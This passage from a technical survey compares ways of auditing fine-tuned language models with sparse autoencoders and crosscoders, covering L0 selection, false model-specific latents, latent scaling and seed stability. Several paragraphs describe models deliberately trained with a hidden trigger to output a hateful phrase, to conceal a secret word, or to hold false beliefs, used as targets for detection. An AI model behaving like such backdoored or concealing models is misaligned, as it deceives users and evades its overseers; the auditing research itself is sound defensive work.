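The last target gives each model its own best L0, which requires a measure of what is best. Reconstruction error alone is a poor measure because an SAE that can use more latents usually reconstructs better, so selecting on it tends to favour the weakest penalty. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses reconstruction error to judge a sweep of five learning rates and five values of $\lambda$. Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting on labelled concepts, but for the last four layers of their smallest DINOv3 model they got L0s of 160, 84, 24 and 95. The abrupt changes between neighbouring layers suggest that some of the variation comes from the coarse grid or from chance.

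### Two curves that cannot match

In this invented example, the error of the SAEs falls with L0 on both models, but the modified model is harder to reconstruct:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{base}} = \frac{1.6}{\sqrt{L_0}}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{mod}} = \frac{2.4}{\sqrt{L_0}}$$

Suppose also that errors matter less to the modified model's predictions. Inserting the reconstructions raises the baseline's loss by 2 × FVU and the modified model's by 1 × FVU. Finally, let the best L0 be 100 for the baseline and 144 for the modified model. Each cell gives the baseline's value first:

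| Target | L0 | FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal L0 of 64 | 64 / 64 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.30 |
| Equal FVU of 0.20 | 64 / 144 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| Equal rise in loss of 0.40 | 64 / 36 | 0.20 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Each model's best L0 | 100 / 144 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.20 |

The two FVU curves never cross, so no pair of SAEs can match in both L0 and FVU. The first three rows use the same baseline SAE, but the L0 of the modified model's SAE ranges from 36 to 144. The auditor might conclude that the modified model uses more than twice as many features per token as the baseline if she matches the SAEs on FVU, but about half as many if she matches them on the rise in loss.

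The choice also affects how latents are matched. If both SAEs have the same width, equal FVU makes the modified model's latents fire 2.25 times as often on average. When two latents differin frequency by that ratio, their Jaccard similarity can't exceed 1/2.25, or about 0.44, even if the baseline's latent fires only on tokens where its partner also fires. A cutoff of 0.5 would label both latents model-specific.

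### How a low L0 mixes features

Comparing two models' SAEs at the same L0 is fair only if that L0 suits both models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that an SAE can learn the wrong directions if its L0 is too low or too high.

A small calculation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that features A and B have strength 1 and orthogonal directions $a$ and $b$ of length one, and that the SAE can afford a latent for A but not for B. Let B be present on a fraction $q_1$ of the tokens with A and a fraction $q_0$ of the tokens without it. On tokens without A, the SAE can only use its decoder bias, and the best amount of $b$ in the bias is the average, $q_0$. On tokens with A, the best amount is $q_1$, so A's latent should supply the difference. Its best decoder vector is

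$$a + (q_1 - q_0)\, b$$

If $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_0 = 0.3$, A's latent includes half of B's direction. This reduces the average squared error on A's tokens from 0.41 to 0.16, but the latent no longer represents A alone. If B is less common when A is present, the latent includes a negative component of B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

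They tested this on artificial activations built from known features. The first set had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature's direction. When they made the correlations negative, this component was negative.

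A larger set had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, especially the latents for common features. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. An auditor who chose the SAE with the lower error at equal L0 would reject the correct dictionary. In their later *SynthSAEBench* work, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso again found that the architecture with the best reconstruction did not have the best latents.

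This can create false differences in an audit. Suppose that the modified model represents twice as many features per token as the baseline, and that the auditor uses the baseline's correct L0 for both. A latent in the baseline's SAE then represents one feature. If its counterpart in the modified model's SAE also takes on half the strength of each of five other features, the cosine similarity between them is

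$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 5 \times 0.5^2}} \approx 0.67$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the auditor would report that the feature is missing from the modified model, although its direction hasn't changed.

### Finding the right L0

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that they could measure without knowing it. Most features are absent from any given token, so a latent that represents a single feature should have a projection close to zero on most activations. A latent that mixes many features tends to have larger projections because it overlaps with more of them.

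To compute their score, they take a batch of $B$ activations, subtract the decoder bias, and project each activation onto all $h$ decoder directions. They sort the resulting $Bh$ numbers from largest to smallest and read off the one at position $nB$:

$$s_n = z_{\downarrow}[nB]$$

The number $n$ should be well above any plausible L0. On language models, setting it to about half the number of latents worked best. A lower score suggests less mixing. On the artificial data with 50 features, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 and almost flat just above it. The average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was also lowest at an L0 of 11.

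They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B over a wide range of L0. They checked the score against more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect a known concept. On Llama, the score had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum was in a long, shallow region, so the researchers relied on the "elbow", the point just before the score rises steeply at low L0. In both cases the elbow was at an L0 of about 200, where probing worked best. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at an L0 between 200 and 250.

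They looked up the L0 of public SAEs, found that most were below 100, and concluded that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The evidence for Gemma-2-2B is fairly strong because the score and the probing results agree. The general claim goes further than the evidence, which covers three layers of two small models. All the language-model SAEs also had the same width, so the experiments don't show whether a wider or narrower dictionary would need a different L0.

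The gated SAE experiments offer some independent support for the advice to avoid a low L0. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders with a search algorithm, dictionaries trained with an L0 of about 100 often gave better results than those trained with an L0 of about 10, even when the search could use only 10 latents per token. This result does not fit the toy models, in which the mixed dictionary reconstructed better at a low L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also suggest that L0 may simply be sensitive to latents with very weak activations.

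A single correct L0 may not exist for a real model. The blog post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* claims that the only valid L0 is the true one, but *Sparse but Wrong* reports that in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The same L0 may therefore be too low for some latents and too high for others. Another post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, tries to avoid choosing a single L0 by training one SAE on a low-L0 loss and a high-L0 loss together. This recovered the true features in a toy model, but only after the author had tuned the balance between the two losses.

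The starting L0 also affects which features an SAE learns. On the artificial data, SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect ones. An auditor who adjusts L0 during training should therefore start above the target and lower it for both models' SAEs, or train a new SAE for each value.

### JumpReLU thresholds that settle by themselves

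Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested a version of JumpReLU training that Anthropic published in January 2025. Unlike the original method, it lets gradients pass through the threshold to the SAE's other parameters, and it adds a small penalty that revives dead latents. On the artificial data, L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$ instead of changing steadily with it.

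If this also happened in language models, an auditor could use the same $\lambda$ for both models and each SAE would settle near its own best L0. Using identical settings would then give much the same result as tuning each SAE separately. The evidence from Gemma is less direct. At a high L0, JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at sparse probing, and the researchers suspect that each latent's threshold had stayed near its correct value. But overall L0 could still rise far above 200, so an auditor can't rely on $\lambda$ to produce the right L0.

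### Objections and replies

Tuning gives the auditor more freedom to influence the result, which a single published recipe was meant to prevent. She could try equal L0, then equal FVU, and report whichever shows the more interesting difference. To prevent this, she can publish the target, the range of settings and the selection rule before training any SAEs. The rule has to be exact, such as "choose the lowest L0 whose score is within 5% of the minimum", because a rule like "choose the elbow" leaves room for judgement.

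Tuning one model's SAE more than the other's can also bias the comparison, though less obviously. Suppose the two models are identical and SAE quality varies by chance from run to run, following a normal distribution. On average, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 5 about 1.16. If the auditor tries 20 settings on the baseline and 5 on the modified model, the baseline will seem better by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, only because the auditor tried more settings on it.

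The remedy is to give both models an equal search budget, meaning the same number of runs of the same length. Using the same grid is not quite enough, because a grid centred on the baseline's best setting may not include the best setting for the modified model. If either model's best setting lies at the edge of the grid, the auditor should extend the grid for both. This soon takes a lot of compute. A grid of 24 combinations with three seeds on two models requires training 144 SAEs. If the auditor uses TopK or BatchTopK and compares the models at equal L0, she can set L0 directly and search only over the learning rate.

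She should also choose the settings without looking at the comparison. If she picked the L0 with the highest sharing rate, she would be selecting SAEs that make the models look alike. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing sparsity penalties. It searches for $\lambda$ separately in each configuration, using only reconstruction and a score for how consistent the inputs that activate a latent are. Neither measure uses the labels on which the paper later evaluates the SAEs. The equivalent in an audit is to select each SAE using only its own model and match latents between the models afterwards.

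The score used to select settings must also be reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the measures in *SAEBench* for noise, agreement with known features in synthetic SAEs, and ability to distinguish stages of training. Two measures, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these tests at their standard settings. An auditor who used either measure to choose each model's L0 could get different values for the two models by chance.

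The most difficult objection is that a shared target can hide the difference the auditor is looking for. If fine-tuning makes a model represent more features per token, training both autoencoders to the same L0 removes that difference from the L0 values and may instead produce latents that mix features. If fine-tuning makes the activations harder to reconstruct, training both to the same FVU hides that. Publishing the target in advance doesn't prevent either problem.

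The auditor can reduce this problem by never treating a matched quantity as a finding and by reporting what it took to match it. One result in the invented example is that the modified model reaches the baseline's FVU only at an L0 of 144. If resources allow, she can plan two comparisons from the start, one at equal L0 and one at equal FVU. If a latent has no partner in either comparison, the choice of which quantity to match is less likely to be the reason.

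## The case for one dictionary trained on both models

With two separate SAEs, an auditor has to match latents after training, however carefully she chose the recipes. Wang and colleagues found close matches for many latents between Pythia and Mamba, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) goes too far in arguing that separately trained SAEs rule out a direct comparison of their latents. But a latent may lack a match only because the two training runs divided the same features differently.

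Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that grouping similar latents from separate SAEs might work in theory, but that randomness in SAE training makes it difficult in practice. They were discussing SAEs on different layers, but the same problem arises with different models. They propose the crosscoder instead, which learns one set of latents for both models.

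### One set of latents, two sets of directions

For each token, the crosscoder's encoder reads both models' activations and computes a single value for each latent. Most experiments compare a base model with a chat model fine-tuned from it, so the formulas here use those names:

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

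Each latent has two decoder directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j h_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j h_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

The loss adds the two squared errors and an L1 penalty weighted by the lengths of both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j h_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)$$

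The two directions of a latent don't need to be similar, or even have the same number of dimensions. They share the text on which the latent fires. The method also extends to more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to a series of snapshots from a model's pre-training.

The penalty adds the two lengths instead of treating both directions as a single vector, whose length would be $\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. The difference matters when a latent is of little use to the base model. As the base direction shrinks, the derivative of the sum with respect to its length stays at 1, so the penalty keeps shrinking it until the length is zero. The derivative of the square root falls towards zero along with the length, so the penalty has less and less effect. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken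 and colleagues, reports that the square-root version doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model. Whether an L1 crosscoder finds any model-specific latents can therefore depend on how its penalty combines the two lengths.

### The relative norm score

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should have a length near zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sort latents by the relative lengths of their two directions:

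$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the base direction is zero, 0 if the chat direction is zero, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) classifies a latent as base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared if it scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if it scores from 0.9 to 1. So a chat-only latent can have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

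These cutoffs vary between studies. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues divide one length by the sum of both and require at least 0.95, so the shorter direction can be at most about 5% as long as the longer one. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits the cutoffs separately for each training run, so the same pair of lengths can count as exclusive in one run and shared in another.

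The score also depends on the scale of the activations. If the chat model represented everything the base model does, but with activations 1.5 times as large, every chat direction would be 1.5 times as long as its base direction. Every latent would then score 0.67, outside the shared range. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat model, and their scores shifted upwards. Normalising the activations would prevent this shift.

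Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The scores formed three clear clusters, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model. The researchers called this result preliminary, and they could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. For almost all shared latents, the two directions were closely aligned. A few thousand, which an auditor looking only at lengths would miss, had directions that were nearly unrelated or even opposed, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

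### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Minder and colleagues argue that the L1 loss can produce three clear clusters of latents by itself, so the clusters may not reflect three real kinds. They identify two ways in which the loss can make a concept look chat-only when the base model also represents it.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". The L1 penalty shrinks a concept separately in each model, as it does in ordinary SAEs, so a concept of strength $s$ is reconstructed with strength $\max(0, s - \lambda/2)$. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the reconstructed strengths are 0.75 and 0.05. The base direction is then a fifteenth as long as the chat direction, so the score is 0.97. Without shrinkage it would be 0.85, below the chat-only range. If the base strength is 0.25 or less, the base direction disappears and the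 score is exactly 1. The missing part of the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose that it always has strength $\alpha$ and that its directions have length one. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with two latents that always fire together, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. The reconstructions are identical, and so are the penalties:

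$$\alpha(1 + 1) = \alpha(1 + 0) + \alpha(0 + 1)$$

The L1 loss is therefore the same for both solutions. With the two-latent solution, the auditor would report that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another, although nothing changed.

The L1 loss can favour the wrong solution when the models use a concept on overlapping but different texts. An accurate description then needs three latents: one for the texts where both models use the concept and one for each model's additional texts. But two model-specific latents can achieve the same loss and leave a latent free to represent something else.

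BatchTopK should reduce both problems because it has no L1 penalty and limits how many latents can be active, so using two latents for a shared concept wastes one. The crosscoder version ranks each latent by its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors.

### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a latent's chat direction is present in the base model's activations when the latent fires. They call this latent scaling. For a target vector $y_i$ on each token $i$, they find the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that fits best:

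$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \|\beta\, h_{ij}\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\|_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i h_{ij}\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 \sum_i h_{ij}^2}$$

Suppose the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent or present at one strength. Then $\beta$ is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. Because features overlap, $\beta$ can be above zero even for a concept that the base model lacks. The researchers therefore compute $\beta$ for both models and divide the base value by the chat value.

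The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ and the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ use different targets. The target for $\nu^\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the other latents fail to reconstruct, and a high value indicates complete shrinkage. The target for $\nu^r$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction, and a high value means that other latents already supply the concept in the base model, which indicates latent decoupling. A chat-only latent passes if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

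In the following cases, a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

| Strength in the base model | How the crosscoder represents it | Norm score | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one latent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | one latent | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| 1 | a separate latent for each model | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | one shared latent | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The norm score labels the first three chat-only, but only the first passes latent scaling. (The error ratio in the third row isn't zero because the base model's own latent also suffers from shrinkage.)

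### L1 and BatchTopK on the same models

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and conversations. Both crosscoders used activations from layer 13 of 26, had 73,728 latents and reached an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5, respectively.

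An auditor who trained only the L1 crosscoder would therefore have reported almost 24 times as many chat-only latents as one who trained only the BatchTopK crosscoder, even though the models, layer, width and approximate L0 were the same. A joint dictionary removes the need for matching, but the differences it shows between the models still depend on its architecture and training settings.

Latent scaling suggests that most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false. The researchers repeated the test on four more pairs of models and counted latents with a ratio above 0.6 as false:

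| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical text | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The Gemma L1 crosscoder also showed direct evidence of decoupling. It had 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly on different texts, so not all of them were errors. Such pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept, though not a new concept. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs.

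Under BatchTopK, the norm score correlated well with both ratios from latent scaling (Pearson correlations of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio). But the usual cutoff of 0.9 seems too strict for this architecture, because it labelled only 134 latents chat-only, while 301 had ratios below 0.2.

The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the sparsity rule. The crosscoders had a similar L0, but on held-out text the L1 crosscoder explained 83.6% of the variance in the base model and 84.9% in the chat model, compared with 88.1% and 87.0% for BatchTopK. The decoder directions also started with a length of 0.05 under L1 and 1.0 under BatchTopK, because each needed a suitable starting length to converge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers changed the BatchTopK starting length to 0.3 and gradually lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 200 to prevent dead latents. Still,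 the L1 penalty is probably the main cause, because the two mechanisms follow from the L1 loss and the pattern recurred in all five pairs.

### A test of the model's behaviour

Latent scaling is itself a measure that Minder and colleagues designed, so they also tested whether the latents it selects affect what the chat model does. They took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

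$$x^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} h_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then used KL divergence to measure the gap between these next-token predictions and the chat model's own. The gap is largest with no latents added. To test all latents together, they also replaced the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's. This closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. The figures were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders, so both captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference.

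The norm score identified the useful latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest scores in each crosscoder and split them in half. Under BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the bottom half closed only 6%. Under L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder did contain useful latents that an auditor relying on the norm score would have been unable to identify.

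Both crosscoders failed to reconstruct part of the chat model's activations. Over full responses, transferring the missing part closed slightly more of the gap than transferring the reconstruction. An auditor who inspects only latents could therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers alone closed about as much of the gap as using the most chat-specific half of the latents did. The format of the training text should therefore affect how many chat-only latents a crosscoder finds. Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same layer of the same two models, using text without Gemma's chat format. In that crosscoder, 265 of the 16,384 latents (1.6%) were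 chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing format and the smaller width could explain the difference.

All of these tests examined the middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers did not explore the effects of width and sparsity, so it isn't clear that BatchTopK would do as well with other settings. They also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires on different texts after fine-tuning.

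### Small changes and limited capacity

The BatchTopK crosscoders found no new latents in the medical and reasoning models. Fine-tuning may have added no new concepts, but BatchTopK also favours shared latents, which could also explain the result. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. They tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed their test.

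Dictionary width affects this competition. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained crosscoders on artificial activations with known features. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. With 700 features and 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two models but also reduces two errors, so a worthwhile shared latent has twice the net benefit of a comparable exclusive one. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent therefore has to cover several features to compete, which makes it fire more often.

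In Claude models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to texts that seemed unrelated. If the artificial example is a good guide, their obscurity reflects the size of the dictionary more than the fine-tuned model. To fix this, the researchers forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models and gave them a much weaker penalty, so that they would absorb common features. They then compared a helpful model with a version trained to repeat a hateful phrase when given a particular tag. Most of the exclusive latents now each responded to a single concept, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour.

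Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that neither BatchTopK nor reserved shared latents are enough when fine-tuning is narrow, such as training a model to conceal one secret word. The change is so small and rare that it barely affects the reconstruction error, so the available slots go to shared latents. Their method reserves 20% of the dictionary for a set $S$ of shared latents and adds a loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

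$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \notin S} h_j\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\|_2^2$$

Only the non-shared latents can reduce this loss. To make the differences larger, the researchers include responses generated by each model in the training text and run them through both models.

The researchers tested ten fine-tuned models with known changes, including false beliefs and harmful tendencies. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme norm scores and added or subtracted their directions while the model generated text, which reliably changed the trained behaviours. The method outperformed SAE-based alternatives but only matched a method that examines activation differences directly, so the results don't show that finding such changes requires a dictionary. The test also measures detection more than false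 alarms, because the researchers examined only three latents per model, from dictionaries of 17,000 to 20,000.

Measures based on decoder norms may miss other problems too. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that crosscoders trained across several layers of one model have a fault that these measures do not reveal. These crosscoders were also worse than single-layer SAEs at detecting known concepts. The experiments compared layers, not models, so they don't show whether crosscoders trained on two models have the same fault.

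### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder identifies a latent by when it fires, so it can also compare unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to do this, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The models' tokenizers differ, so the researchers paired activations by expanding windows of text. In a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had Qwen directions. In these latents, the Llama direction accounted for an average of 89% of the two directions' combined length.

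Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance into latents for Llama, latents for Qwen and shared latents. The decoder can't use one model's exclusive latents to reconstruct the other model's activations, so these latents are fully exclusive. On artificial data, this version found more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but usually also produced more false ones. They accept the extra false ones because they think missing a difference is worse for an auditor than a false alarm. They recommend the method for initial screening and acknowledge that most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

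To check exclusivity without the crosscoder, they learned a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to transfer each latent's direction to the other model. They then compared how the direction affected each model's responses. By this test, a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism were both highly exclusive. This means the other model has no equivalent direction with the same effect, though it may still have the concept.

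Some of these findings depended on the settings and the random seed. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for exclusive latents, the Chinese Communist Party latent appeared with all three seeds, but the American exceptionalism latent appeared with only two. With 1% or 3% reserved, some of the narrower political latents did not appear. A joint dictionary removes the differences between two separate training runs, but an auditor still needs to train it with several seeds to see how much the results vary.

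A fixed partition also makes the number of exclusive latents meaningless as a finding, because the auditor chose it, and that choice varies widely between papers. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive latents, and Kassem and colleagues left 80% for non-shared ones. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* forces 6% of the latents to be shared.

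### Reusing one model's autoencoder

Applying a base model's SAE to its fine-tuned version takes less compute than training one dictionary on both models, and it mostly worked in *Gemma Scope* and *DLM-Scope*. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this gives a different kind of comparison. For a given prompt, the auditor can see which of the base model's latents become active only in the fine-tuned model, which reveals old concepts in new contexts. A crosscoder instead describes the difference through model-specific latents. They suspect that the crosscoder is preferable when fine-tuning used a larger amount of compute relative to pre-training.

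In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a middle course by training an SAE on the original model and then continuing to train it on the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so the auditor can compare its direction before and after the further training without searching for a matching latent.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied this to LLaVA-MORE, which adds image input to Llama 3.1 8B. After 31.6 million tokens, SAEs that started from published Llama SAEs had an average FVU of 0.032, compared with 0.050 for SAEs that started from random weights. Some of this advantage could come from the published SAEs' earlier training. SAEs trained only on text tokens kept directions close to the originals, while those trained on image tokens changed greatly in the early layers.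 The researchers therefore used the text-only SAEs to compare the models.

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) selected latents that responded to images and whose cosine similarity with their original direction was in the lowest 25%. In the three families of models they tested, about 5%, 20% and 13% of the latents met both criteria. These percentages don't measure how much each model changed, because a quarter of the latents will always be in the lowest 25%, even if hardly any direction moved. A fixed similarity threshold would be more informative.

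The method also assumes that a latent still represents the same feature after the additional training. Batra and colleagues checked this by matching latents across the full dictionaries, a step that the shared starting point was meant to avoid. If both models accept the same inputs, an auditor can add a control by continuing to train the original SAE on the base model with the same text and settings. If a latent's direction changes just as much in the control, the SAE training is enough to explain the change.

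## How far the recipe changes the features found in one model

If every reasonable recipe found the same latents in a model, it would hardly matter which recipe an auditor used, or whether she used the same one for both models or tuned each SAE separately. Researchers can test whether recipes agree by training several SAEs on one model, because any difference between the SAEs must then come from the recipe or the seed.

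Such experiments bear on three separate questions: whether SAEs with the same architecture agree across seeds, whether SAEs with different architectures agree with each other, and whether the latents are right. An architecture could learn the same wrong latents with every seed. Two architectures could each be perfectly consistent across seeds but divide the model's activity differently. The evidence is strongest on agreement across seeds.

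### Agreement between seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. To match the latents of two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%.

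Training more SAEs helps less than these figures suggest. In the Pythia experiment, 58% of latents had no partner in one other SAE. If every latent had the same independent chance of finding a partner each time, the share with no partner in any of eight other SAEs would be

$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%. The actual share was about 35%. Many latents therefore almost never recur, however many seeds the auditor tries, while others recur nearly every time.

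Latents without a good match in the other SAE can still look meaningful. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given that description, an evaluator model could predict where the latent fired with 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and fired on something unrelated. If the second SAE had been trained on a different model, an auditor might have reported that only the first model represents these citations.

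Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared fewer latents when they had more latents in total or a higher $k$, and more when they trained for longer. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

According to its developers, every SAE in the *Gemma Scope* collection started from the same random seed. Two SAEs from the collection may therefore match better than two with independent seeds would. An auditor can't use the rate at which they share features to estimate how much features vary with the seed.

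### Stability by architecture

Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment on GPT-2 was part of a wider comparison of how many latents are stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) or unstable (in at most 5%). All the SAEs below have 16,384 latents and use the same layer of GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched each one only with SAEs of its own kind:

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
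|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
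| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.)

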